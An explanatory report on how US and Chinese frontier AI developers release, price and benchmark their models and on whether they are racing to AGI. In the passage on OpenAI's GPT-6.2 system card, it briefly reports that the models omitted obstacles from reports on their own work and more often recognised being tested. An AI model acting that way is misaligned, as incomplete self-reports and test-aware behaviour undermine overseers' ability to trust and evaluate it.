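# How Chinese and US frontier AI developers compete and track each other's model releases

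## The developers, and what becomes public when a model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at a given date. About a dozen companies in the United States and China build almost all of them. These companies compete for users and study one another's releases, because a rival's new model shows what is now possible and sometimes how to do it. Governments, investors and safety researchers follow the same releases. Most of this tracking starts on launch day, and how much observers can learn depends on what the developer chose to publish.

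The main choice a developer makes when releasing a model is whether to publish its weights. Weights, or parameters, are numbers set during training that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. The developer of an open-weight model posts them for anyone to download and run, while outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. In *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) points out that "open" usually means only that the weights are public. A fully open-source model would also come with its code and training data, and most models that people call open do not.

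### The companies

In the United States, OpenAI makes the GPT models behind ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude, Google makes Gemini, and xAI (called SpaceXAI in some recent reports) makes Grok. Meta became important with Llama, whose weights it released with some restrictions. In *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, Gul (2026) thinks only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are competing at the very top.

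The Chinese field is more crowded, and its developers have more unusual origins. DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, grew out of a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, is a Tsinghua University spin-off that makes the GLM models. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department added it to the Entity List, a register of firms that need a licence to receive American technology. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, makes Kimi. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group, makes Qwen. By Luong's count, other developers had built more than 100,000 derivative models from Qwen by March 2026. MiniMax is listed on the stock market in Hong Kong, and StepFun is a start-up with its own model family. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, stands out most in video generation. Xiaomi, the phone maker, released its first MiMo model only in 2025.

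Gul is right that a strong Chinese model can come from a company that nobody was watching. Meituan, a food-delivery company, entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which according to Gul was trained entirely on Chinese chips. His figure of "dozens" of competitive Chinese developers is generous, though, because a company can maintain a model family without reaching the frontier.

The other big difference between the two groups is compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a model and, by extension, the chips that supply it. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips and related technology to China through export controls. In the largest training runs of 2025 for which Luong found public figures, xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations for Grok 4 and Alibaba used 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Qwen3-Max, a ratio of about 33 to 1. This compares only one model from each group and excludes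 any training runs whose figures were not disclosed.

### One model, from training to download

Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched in October 2026, passed through most of the stages that a release can have.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the phase in which a developer takes a model that has already learned from a mass of text and improves it on particular kinds of task. Moonshot used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score, across hundreds of subject areas. Outsiders see almost nothing of post-training while it happens, and afterwards they depend on the developer's account, which may leave out awkward details such as distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. American companies accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models,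 and a launch post cannot settle whether the accusations are true.

The developer then tests the model internally on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for scoring and comparing models, and decides on safeguards, which are the training, filters and access limits meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Moonshot reported a score of 61.2% on Kimi Code Bench, up from 55.95% for K3, but the benchmark is its own. The cybersecurity result is more informative. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company removed hacking data before it released the weights. According to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the final model solves 81% of the problems in a hard cybersecurity benchmark, against 90.5% for a version without the restrictions. So Moonshot had a model in house that was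 somewhat better at hacking than the one it released.

Developers also use new models themselves before anyone else can. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) reports, based on Anthropic's documentation, that the company's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April. The February and April versions may not have been the same, as scaling01 concedes, but rivals who count from launch dates will miss this kind of head start until the developer discloses it.

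Developers release some models only to selected users, and Anthropic does this as a standing arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to all users. Mythos lacks those safeguards, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, and organisations have to apply for it and pass verification. A competitor who pays for Fable is therefore testing the model with some of its abilities blocked. Outside evaluators may see more, but the public sees only what they and the developer agree to publish. For example, the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour.

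On 23 October Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in its apps and through its API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to a model and receive its answers. Anyone with an account could then ask it their own questions, time its answers and work out what a task costs. Developers charge by the token, a unit of text about as long as a short word. Moonshot charged 2 dollars per million input tokens and 10 dollars per million output tokens. Outsiders can use an API to measure what a model does, but they can't directly see how large it is or how it works.

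The model that answers under a given name can also change. DeepSeek (2026) announced in September that from the 14th it would answer all requests for its V4 Pro model with the newer V4.1 Flash, until V4.1 Pro was ready. In November Chinese users became convinced that V4.1 Pro had arrived unannounced. 凤凰网's *期待已久的大的终于出现了* (2026), a user-posted article on the Phoenix news portal, relied on one software developer's private test of 50 tasks, in which the August version of V4 Pro had passed 24 and the model now answering under that name passed 32. The article interpreted this as a secret trial of the new model and predicted a launch within about a week. But the higher score could also have come from V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek rated above V4 Pro and had said would answer those requests. At the start of December V4.1 Flash was still the model named in 聯合新聞網's *DeepSeek開源華為昇騰生產級推理程式碼 已跑起DeepSeek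 V4.1*, a Taiwanese report on the code DeepSeek uses to serve its users from Huawei chips. The users had probably detected a real change but may well have misread its cause.

The last stage exists only for open-weight models. Moonshot had promised the K3.1 Pro weights by 4 November, and TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed on the 5th that they were on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. Outsiders could then check the design. K3.1 Pro has about 2.8 trillion parameters, with about 104 billion active at a time. This design, called a mixture of experts, sends each piece of text through a small part of the model, which greatly reduces the calculation needed. Users may also modify and redistribute the model, on two conditions that Metro Libre describes. A company that sells access to it and takes in more than $20 million a year needs a separate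 agreement with Moonshot, and products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must display the model's name.

A model that is free to download can still be hard to run. news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* warns that a model of this size needs very powerful hardware, and DeepSeek invited organisations with some 2,000 graphics chips to get in touch about large-scale use of V4.1 Flash. Most people will use such models through a hosting company, and Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* notes that some hosts have charged less than DeepSeek itself. Developers cannot take back weights they have released, so no government order to take Kimi offline could reach every copy. Gangwar recalls that earlier versions of Fable and Mythos, by contrast, went offline because of US government directives.

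### What each kind of release gives away

DeepSeek's launch of V4.1 Flash on 10 September 2026 is the fullest example of the open pattern, with the announcement, API, weights and technical report all released together. The weights are under the MIT License, which permits commercial use with few conditions (Franzen, 2026, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*). DeepSeek disclosed the model's total size, 552 billion parameters, and described an unusual asymmetric design that activates 8 billion parameters to read input and 16 billion to write output. It also reported that the KV cache, the working memory that holds text the model has already read, needs a quarter as much fast memory and an eighth as much storage as in the previous generation. A rival laboratory can try these ideas and inspect the weights to check whether the description is true.

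OpenAI released GPT-6.2 on 17 November in a large version, Astra, and a lighter one, Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents them as products for professional work. The technical details are in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). A system card is a developer's report on a model's abilities, risks and tests at release, and it can be long and frank. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) drew a good deal from this one. In a test with recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Neither model broke into a fully protected target. The card also includes unflattering results. When reporting on their work, both new models more often left out obstacles they had met, and Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

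A competitor learns much less from such a card about how to build the model. In the earlier GPT-6 Astra card, the chapter on data and training takes up about a page, while the chapter on whether humans can monitor the model's reasoning runs for more than 25. OpenAI and Anthropic both keep their parameter counts confidential, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China’s AI blitz puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a ‘death zone’*. The effect shows in Luong's comparison of model sizes, which gives a single figure for Qwen3-Max, a trillion parameters, but only an estimate for Grok 4, 1.7 to 3 trillion.

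American developers disclose more about safety. DeepSeek's announcement of V4.1 Flash has sections on design, memory, the API and the weights, but none on safety tests, while Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5.2 has a section on safety and alignment. An American analyst can therefore learn a lot about how a Chinese model is built but little about the risks its developers saw, at least from the launch announcement. A Chinese analyst has the opposite problem with an American model. A system card is also the developer's own account. Readers can test the public model against it, but they cannot rerun the tests that OpenAI ran on versions without the usual filters.

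A developer's nationality is only a rough guide to what it makes public. Alibaba sold its largest Qwen models, the Max series, purely as a service until August 2026, when it announced that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Three months later it returned to a closed release with Qwen4-Max Preview. OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*, a Korean comparison of that month's Chinese launches, reported that the model came without a parameter count, benchmark scores or any plan for open weights, and was available only through a monthly subscription. OpenAI discloses more than that. In December, UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia expands lineup* (2026), citing CNBC, reported that Amazon had released its first open-weight model. Hugging Face, the shared site where Chinese developers post their weights, may also change owners. Shivam (2026), in *AI in 2026*, reports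 that Nvidia, the American company whose best chips those developers have trouble buying, has agreed to buy the site for 12.93 billion dollars and expects to complete the deal in the first half of 2027.

### The launches that matter

The dates below are those of the public announcement, or of first restricted access where there was no general release.

| Date | Model | Developer | What outsiders got |
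|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open weights |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Open weights |
| 7 April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Restricted access, system card |
| 16 July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Open-weight model, 2.8 trillion parameters |
| Early August 2026 | Qwen3.8-Max | Alibaba | Service, with a promise of open weights |
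| 13 August 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro (upgraded version) | DeepSeek | Update to an existing open-weight model |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Closed model, system card |
| 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | Weights, technical report and API together |
| 23 October 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Apps and API, then weights on 4 November |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Fable for all users, Mythos for verified organisations |
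| 11–18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon | Google | Closed models |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI | Closed models, system card |
| Week of 19 November 2026 | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba | Subscription-only preview earlier in the month |

R1 is first on the list because, according to Luong, it signalled that a Chinese laboratory could come close to the frontier despite the export controls. V4 Pro is listed by the date of its upgrade, which China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026) reported; the original was in use before Kimi K3. The dates for Google's three models come from HeadTopics' *アンソロピックのClaude価格引き下げやGoogle、OpenAIの新モデル投入などでAI界隈が活発化*, a Japanese news digest that also mentions a limited trial of xAI's Grok 4.8. The full Qwen4-Max was released within weeks of its preview, according to OhmyNews' *중국 AI기업들, 미국 GPU로부터 독립하는 4가지 방식*.

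Even this list omits many releases. Euronews' *OpenAI, Meta and xAI unleash flurry of new AI models this week* (2026) covers a single week in July, and DeepSeek revised V4.1 Flash on 17 October, which The Straits Times' *DeepSeek pushes out ‘faster, leaner’ updated AI model* reported as a minor update. Kimi K3 came out seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Claude Fable 5. At this pace, comparisons quickly go out of date. Moonshot compared K3.1 Pro with GPT-6 Astra at launch, and OpenAI released Astra's successor 25 days later.

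## Money, prices and market share: what the two industries compete over

Launching a new frontier model every few weeks takes a lot of money, and by the usual count American companies have far more of it. Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, put private AI investment in 2025 at $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, more than 23 times as much in the United States. American companies produced 50 notable models that year and Chinese ones 30, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026). Chinese companies therefore seem to produce far more notable models per dollar invested, partly because the investment figure leaves out much of the money that pays for their models.

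The $12.4 billion figure covers deals that appear in databases of private capital, such as venture funding rounds, but not what large companies spend out of their own revenue. Chan, a China researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years (Chan 2026). That is almost $18 billion a year from one company, more than the supposed national total.

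Luong cites Bloomberg Intelligence estimates that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI capital expenditure in 2025, mostly for data centres and chips, while China's major cloud companies spent less than $40 billion, a ratio of about 9 to 1. But the Chinese group does not include ByteDance, and Bank of America put China's total at $98 billion, which would bring the ratio below 4 to 1. The gap was probably growing again in 2026. Chan reported that the four American companies planned to spend $650 billion that year, while Bloomberg Intelligence had expected Chinese spending to stay flat.

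State money is harder to count. Stanford HAI warns that private figures probably understate Chinese spending, because government guidance funds, which invest public money in companies, put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly, that is a little under $8 billion a year, and adding it to the private total would cut the ratio from 23 to about 14. The spending was surely uneven, though, since most of the industry didn't exist in 2000. "AI firms" is also a much wider category than frontier developers. Some state support isn't investment. According to Luong, provinces have offered to halve cloud companies' electricity bills, and the central government pays for users' access to models. The US government spends on AI too, though Stanford HAI found only about $20.4 billion in contracts and grants from 2013 to 2024.

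None of these corrections brings China level with the United States. Capital expenditure is the most useful comparison for frontier models because it comes closest to measuring the computing capacity that developers can use. By that measure, the American lead is between fourfold and ninefold.

### How much cheaper Chinese models are

Chinese developers have responded with low prices. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models, found that one complex workload cost $0.03 with DeepSeek V4 Flash and $3.15 with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the Los Angeles Times reported in August 2026. This 105-fold difference depends on the choice of models. V4 Flash was unusually cheap even for a Chinese model, Fable 5 was one of the most expensive American ones, and the two were not equally capable. Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max performed better than V4 Flash on Artificial Analysis's charts and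 cost more.

The price gap is smaller between equally capable models. In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on Artificial Analysis's overall index. Luong gives their prices as $1.20 and $4.81 per million tokens, in a blend of three input tokens to one output token, so the Chinese model cost a quarter as much. By the same formula, Moonshot's October price for Kimi K3.1 Pro is $4. The price of Moonshot's best model had more than tripled in nine months, to nearly what GPT-5.2 had cost at the start of the year. The new model was also much better, but a Chinese developer that gets close to the frontier evidently feels able to charge more.

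Prices per token can also mislead, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes the analyst Brendan Burke, who calls American frontier systems "token hogs" because their developers design them to explore. It also quotes Ameya Kanitkar, whose company Larridin measures how businesses use AI. He said that among Larridin's customers, Chinese models handled about 75% of engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of American ones. This is one vendor's figure, and it depends heavily on what counts as "reasonably well".

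Some customers now use both American and Chinese models. Dermot McGrath, who runs a consultancy in Shanghai, told the Los Angeles Times that when he researches hundreds of companies at a time, he has Anthropic's Claude Code draft the plan and DeepSeek carry it out. If many customers work this way, American developers will keep the hardest part of each job but lose most of the tokens.

### Why give the weights away?

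Chinese developers have several reasons to publish their models' weights, even though a company that has spent heavily on training a model would normally want to charge everyone who uses it. Some of these reasons also explain the low prices.

One reason Chinese developers release open models is that Chinese customers are less willing than others to pay for software, according to Luong, so a developer gives up less revenue by making its model free. Another is the shortage of chips and capital. A developer with limited computing capacity would struggle to serve users worldwide from its own data centres, but users who download the weights supply the hardware themselves. Chan adds that open models appeal to developers who want strong performance at low cost. Those developers adapt and build on the models, and Luong argues that their improvements feed back into the next generation.

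The Chinese government also supports open models. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) draws on Chinese policy documents to identify three aims behind this support: a larger community of developers, common technical standards, and less dependence on foreign technology. President Xi Jinping called for open-source development at the opening of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference. Z.ai and Moonshot, which used to keep some models closed, have moved towards more open releases.

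Jin and colleagues also tested whether American restrictions pushed China in this direction. They counted "forks" on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. A fork is a copy of someone else's project, usually made to change it. Around major US policy events, such as new export controls, forks of language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project per week among those associated with China, and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The difference was largest when the controls directly affected advanced chips. This fits the idea that developers turn to models they can run themselves when they fear losing access to foreign technology, but it can't prove it. The field was growing quickly throughout, and other things happened in the same weeks. Both governments had also promoted open-source AI before the controls tightened, so the restrictions probably strengthened an existing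 policy.

Luong leaves open whether the Chinese approach is a real preference or an adaptation to necessity. Companies' behaviour suggests that they treat it as a business decision and will reverse it when the finances change, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max. Closed models bring in much more direct revenue, as Chan points out, and downloads do not pay for training a company's next model.

### Chinese developers against each other

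The low prices are aimed at Chinese competitors at least as much as at American ones. Rob Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese providers had "become trapped in a brutal price war" in which they put market share ahead of profit. He singled out ByteDance, whose prices he put at 99% below prevailing market rates. Few companies can sell at such prices for long without another source of income, which ByteDance and Alibaba have but a start-up such as Moonshot, which depends on investors, does not.

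DeepSeek made matters worse for the companies in the middle. Analysts began to refer to a "DeepSeek death zone" on Artificial Analysis's chart of price against ability. A model is in this zone if it costs more than DeepSeek's without being better, or if it costs the same but is less capable. Its developer can then cut prices further or spend more on a stronger model. Moonshot and Alibaba chose to build stronger models, with more than 2 trillion parameters.

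The lead among these companies changes quickly. In June 2026 Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was the highest-ranked open model in the world. In mid-July Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the most expensive American models, and at the start of August Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max appeared to match or beat Claude Fable 5. Over the same summer, DeepSeek led on price and ByteDance led on video. Gul thinks China may never have a single company that overtakes the American leaders on everything, and that different companies will beat them at different things.

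He sees this as a strength because China stays near the frontier even if one or two developers fail. But it also means that many developers share a limited supply of chips. A government that wanted only the most powerful possible model would have good reason to concentrate them.

### Customers in the rest of the world

American and Chinese developers compete most directly in other countries. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told the Los Angeles Times that many governments do not want to take a side yet. Low prices and free model weights make it easier for them to use both American and Chinese models.

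How well each group is doing depends on the measure. Chinese models have passed American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, according to Chan, and Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular open family. Airbnb relies heavily on Qwen for its customer-service agent. OpenRouter is a marketplace where developers can reach many companies' models. According to Gul, Xiaomi's models accounted for nearly a fifth of all tokens there within a year of their first release, and Meituan's LongCat 2.0 reached the top three within weeks.

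These numbers are impressive, but they come from the places where Chinese models should do best. Downloads are free, and some people never use what they download. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices and switch easily, and its data excludes customers who pay OpenAI or Google directly. The American companies remain far ahead in revenue.

Jin and colleagues found that researchers at American companies refer to Chinese models quite often in their papers, but American patents hardly mention them. Jin's team suspects that lawyers and procurement rules discourage companies from admitting that they use Chinese technology. If so, Chinese models have more American commercial users than the patents suggest, although we can't tell how many from the missing mentions.

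Cheap competition matters to American companies even where they keep their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to go public at valuations of at least $1 trillion, which require high margins. The investor Kai-Fu Lee told the Los Angeles Times that without Chinese open models, the two companies "would be laughing all the way to the bank". Lee has an interest in saying this, because his company sells services based on open models, but his logic is sound. However, the two companies' closest rivals in ability are each other and Google. Google and OpenAI were launching new models in the same weeks that Anthropic cut Claude's prices in November, which is enough to explain the cut without Chinese competition.

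### Is it a race?

American politicians and executives usually describe this competition as a race. The companies are clearly trying to outdo each other, but people in Washington often use the word to make a stronger claim, that the United States and China are both trying to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people at most intellectual work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed them.

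*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) explains why some people think coming first matters so much. They expect AI systems to take over most of the work of AI research at some point. Whoever reaches that point first would then improve faster than everyone else, so even a small lead would keep growing. The leader could use its AI to develop new weapons and defences until it could disable any rival with little loss to itself. The argument also assumes that the winner can control its own superintelligence, which many researchers doubt. If every step holds, coming second is worth nothing, and neither country can slow down without risking defeat.

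*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a critique by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic among the supporters of this view. Both have said that a more democratic world depends on democracies getting to AGI first. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a Manhattan Project-style programme to acquire AGI. Members of both parties in Congress use the language of racing. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who called the competition with China an "arms race", and at a Senate hearing in May 2025 the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both spoke of beating China.

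Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at the University of Cambridge, thinks China's aims have been misread. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he argues that American companies are racing to AGI and that China's strategy serves long-term development. He wrote elsewhere that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

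*How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in Transformer in May 2026, summarises research that its writer did with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others into who promoted the story of an AI race. In 2017, for example, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required safety testing, warned that it would let China take the lead. The article criticises OpenAI and Anthropic, among other companies, and discloses that Transformer's main funder once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic.

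The history shows that the story was useful to the people who told it, which is a reason to check it but doesn't prove it false. China's actions are better evidence. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, the government's main plan for the technology, does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 includes only a promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", and the Chinese term for AGI is closer to "general-purpose AI", which does not suggest a rival to the human mind. The government has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing capacity, which a state project to build AGI would require.

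Chan thinks Chinese policymakers instead want a general-purpose technology that makes factories, hospitals, laboratories and public services more productive. He describes "several different AI races" to build efficient models, spread adoption widely, and put AI in physical machines such as robots and cars. Robotics is a main target of a new $138 billion state venture fund. The Chinese programme that Chan compares to the Manhattan Project aims to make the country self-sufficient in semiconductors.

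The argument that China is not racing to build AGI also has weak points. Beijing would have good reasons to keep a military programme secret, so the absence of AGI from a published economic plan proves little. The lack of a central computing project is harder to dismiss, but the US government hasn't pooled American companies' chips either. Private companies are driving the pursuit of AGI in the United States, and some Chinese companies say they want to build it too. Amadori and colleagues cite a statement by Alibaba's chief executive that AGI is now the company's primary objective. Chan acknowledges such ambitions at DeepSeek and Alibaba but considers them untypical of the industry. These companies mainly lack money and chips compared with OpenAI or Google.

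Events in 2026 offer some evidence for each side. The very large models from Moonshot and Alibaba make it harder to say that Chinese developers care only about cheap and practical AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that Donald Trump declared in September that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", but that is evidence only of what Washington believes, not Beijing. The United States has also repeatedly relaxed its chip controls, and even allowed sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 to China under certain conditions (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). A government would be unlikely to allow its rival to buy the means to build superintelligence if it were convinced that the first one would decide everything.

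The claim that Beijing is racing to superintelligence is weak on present evidence, and Xi's support for open source is one reason. Nobody who expected a few months' lead to bring permanent dominance would want companies to publish their best models for the rival to download.

The two governments want the same thing in the market for everyday AI. David Sacks, who was Trump's AI adviser, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". Chan describes a similar adoption race from the Chinese side. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* compares this kind of victory to securing oil rather than building nuclear weapons. In such a contest the runner-up still has customers, and a delay of a few months for safety tests loses some sales but doesn't endanger the country's future.

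A real race to superintelligence could still begin. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if it believes the United States already is. An order from Beijing to stop publishing weights, or to pool the chips of competing companies, would be a much clearer sign of such a race than another strong model from Moonshot. Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen4-Max closed, which is a small sign of this kind, but Alibaba is in a price war and has an obvious commercial reason to start charging.

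## Public leaderboards and developers' own scores

Rivals can learn how a new model did in public tests within a day or so of its launch, more quickly and easily than they can learn anything else about it. But the gap between Chinese and American models varies by scoreboard. During 2026 the best Chinese model was 2.7% behind the best American one on one scoreboard, 3% on another and 28% on a third, while on a fourth the average lag since 2023 was seven months. These numbers can all be correct, because each scoreboard uses different questions and scores the answers differently.

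### Votes on Arena

Arena is a website that shows users two answers to the same request, without naming the models, and asks which they prefer. It converts the votes into scores that work like Elo ratings in chess. Only the difference between two scores has a meaning: it predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. If model A is *d* points ahead of model B, the expected share of votes for A is

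1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena with 1,503 points, and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI concluded that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed". Under the formula, a 39-point difference means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the gap was more than 300 points in May 2023. With that gap, voters would have chosen GPT-4 over the best Chinese model roughly 85% of the time.

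Stanford HAI also expressed the gap as 2.7%, which is 39 divided by 1,464. This percentage means very little, because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. Arena could add 1,000 points to every model's score, which would shrink the percentage to 1.6%, or subtract 1,000, which would raise it to 8.4%, and its predictions would stay the same. Rogelberg's article repeats the 2.7% without explaining this, and a reader could easily take it to mean that Chinese models can do 97.3% of what American ones can.

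Even the 56% only measures which answers people prefer on the requests they happen to type. Both models can answer many of those requests well, so the vote often depends on taste, and a model that is much better at long programming projects gains little. In February 2025 DeepSeek R1 was only 5 points behind the best American model on Arena, a gap so small that voters would be expected to choose each model about half the time. Yet Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) recall in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that "no one actually used R1 to do any economically valuable work". That is surely an exaggeration. They think newer Chinese models such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, however, can handle many of the coding jobs for which companies pay Anthropic.

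Developers can also prepare specifically for Arena. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues warned that rankings become less reliable if companies can privately test several variants of a model. They also found that training on extra data from Arena improves a model's results on Arena-style tests. Critics accused Meta of using specialised variants of Llama 4 to climb the rankings, which Meta disputed.

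### Averages of many tests

LiveBench and Artificial Analysis each test models on a range of tasks and combine the results into one score. Bloomberg Intelligence uses LiveBench to track the gap between US and Chinese models. The gap was between 10% and 15% for most of the year before May 2026, then fell to 9% in May and 6% in June, according to Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026). It fell to 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, The Straits Times reported in *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*. DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4.

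A percentage gap makes more sense here than on Arena, because a score of zero means a model got nothing right. But near the top of the scale, a percentage gap makes models look more alike than they are. DeepSeek's model fell 18.9 points short of a perfect score and Anthropic's fell 16.6 short, so DeepSeek's lost about 14% more points. V4.1 Flash ranked only sixth, and just three of the top 15 models were Chinese, so comparing only the best model from each country hides how many strong American models there are.

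A month later the Artificial Analysis index gave a very different picture. Claude Fable 5.2 had 65 points and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, had 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The earlier scores in the table below come from two articles on the DeepLearning.AI site, *GLM-5 Scales Up* and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and from yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

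| Date | Chinese model | American model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | GLM-5: 50 | Claude Opus 4.6: 53 | 3 |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2: 51 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | 9 |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3: 60 | Claude Opus 5: 63 | 3 |
| November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | 18 |

Artificial Analysis changed its method between August and November, so the rows do not form a single trend. The change explains why the best Chinese score is 13 points lower in November, even though Kimi K3.1 Pro is an improved version of Kimi K3. The 18-point gap in November is still fair, because it compares two models on the same tests. The gap has grown since August partly because of stronger American models and partly because of new tests such as Omniscience, which measures how often a model makes things up. Chinese models do worse on that test. Separating the two causes would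 require scoring the August models on the November tests.

An average also depends on which tests it includes. The blogger scaling01 calculated in July that 58% of the index came from short coding problems and agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools. Chinese models have gained most in these areas. *Prediction*, an analysis of 18 Artificial Analysis measures by the company Doubleword, found that open models' lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two. The lag had grown moderately on most other measures, and the average stayed just under five months throughout. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, warns that an average can completely hide a large gap between two models on one test.

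### Turning points into months

The research organisation Epoch AI tries to solve some of these problems with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses Item Response Theory (IRT), a method that estimates models' ability and tests' difficulty together. For each benchmark, the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope *a* shows how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. The formula has the same shape as the one for Elo ratings, with a test in place of the opponent. Epoch fits all the values at once to predict the observed scores as closely as possible. A model can therefore be rated without taking every test, and high scores on easy tests do little to raise its rating.

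The zero of the ECI scale is arbitrary too. Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a percentage difference between two scores would be as meaningless as on Arena. Epoch instead measures the capability lag, the time one side takes to reach a level the other has already reached. For each day, it took the best Chinese score and calculated how long ago the leading American model had last been at or below that level, counting scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to about the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months, ranging from four to 14. The 14-month lag comes from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model surpassed until May 2024.

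When those data ended, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, but Kimi K3 now has. Using Epoch's first test results for Kimi K3, scaling01 estimated its ECI at 155.5, well above o3's score of about 147.

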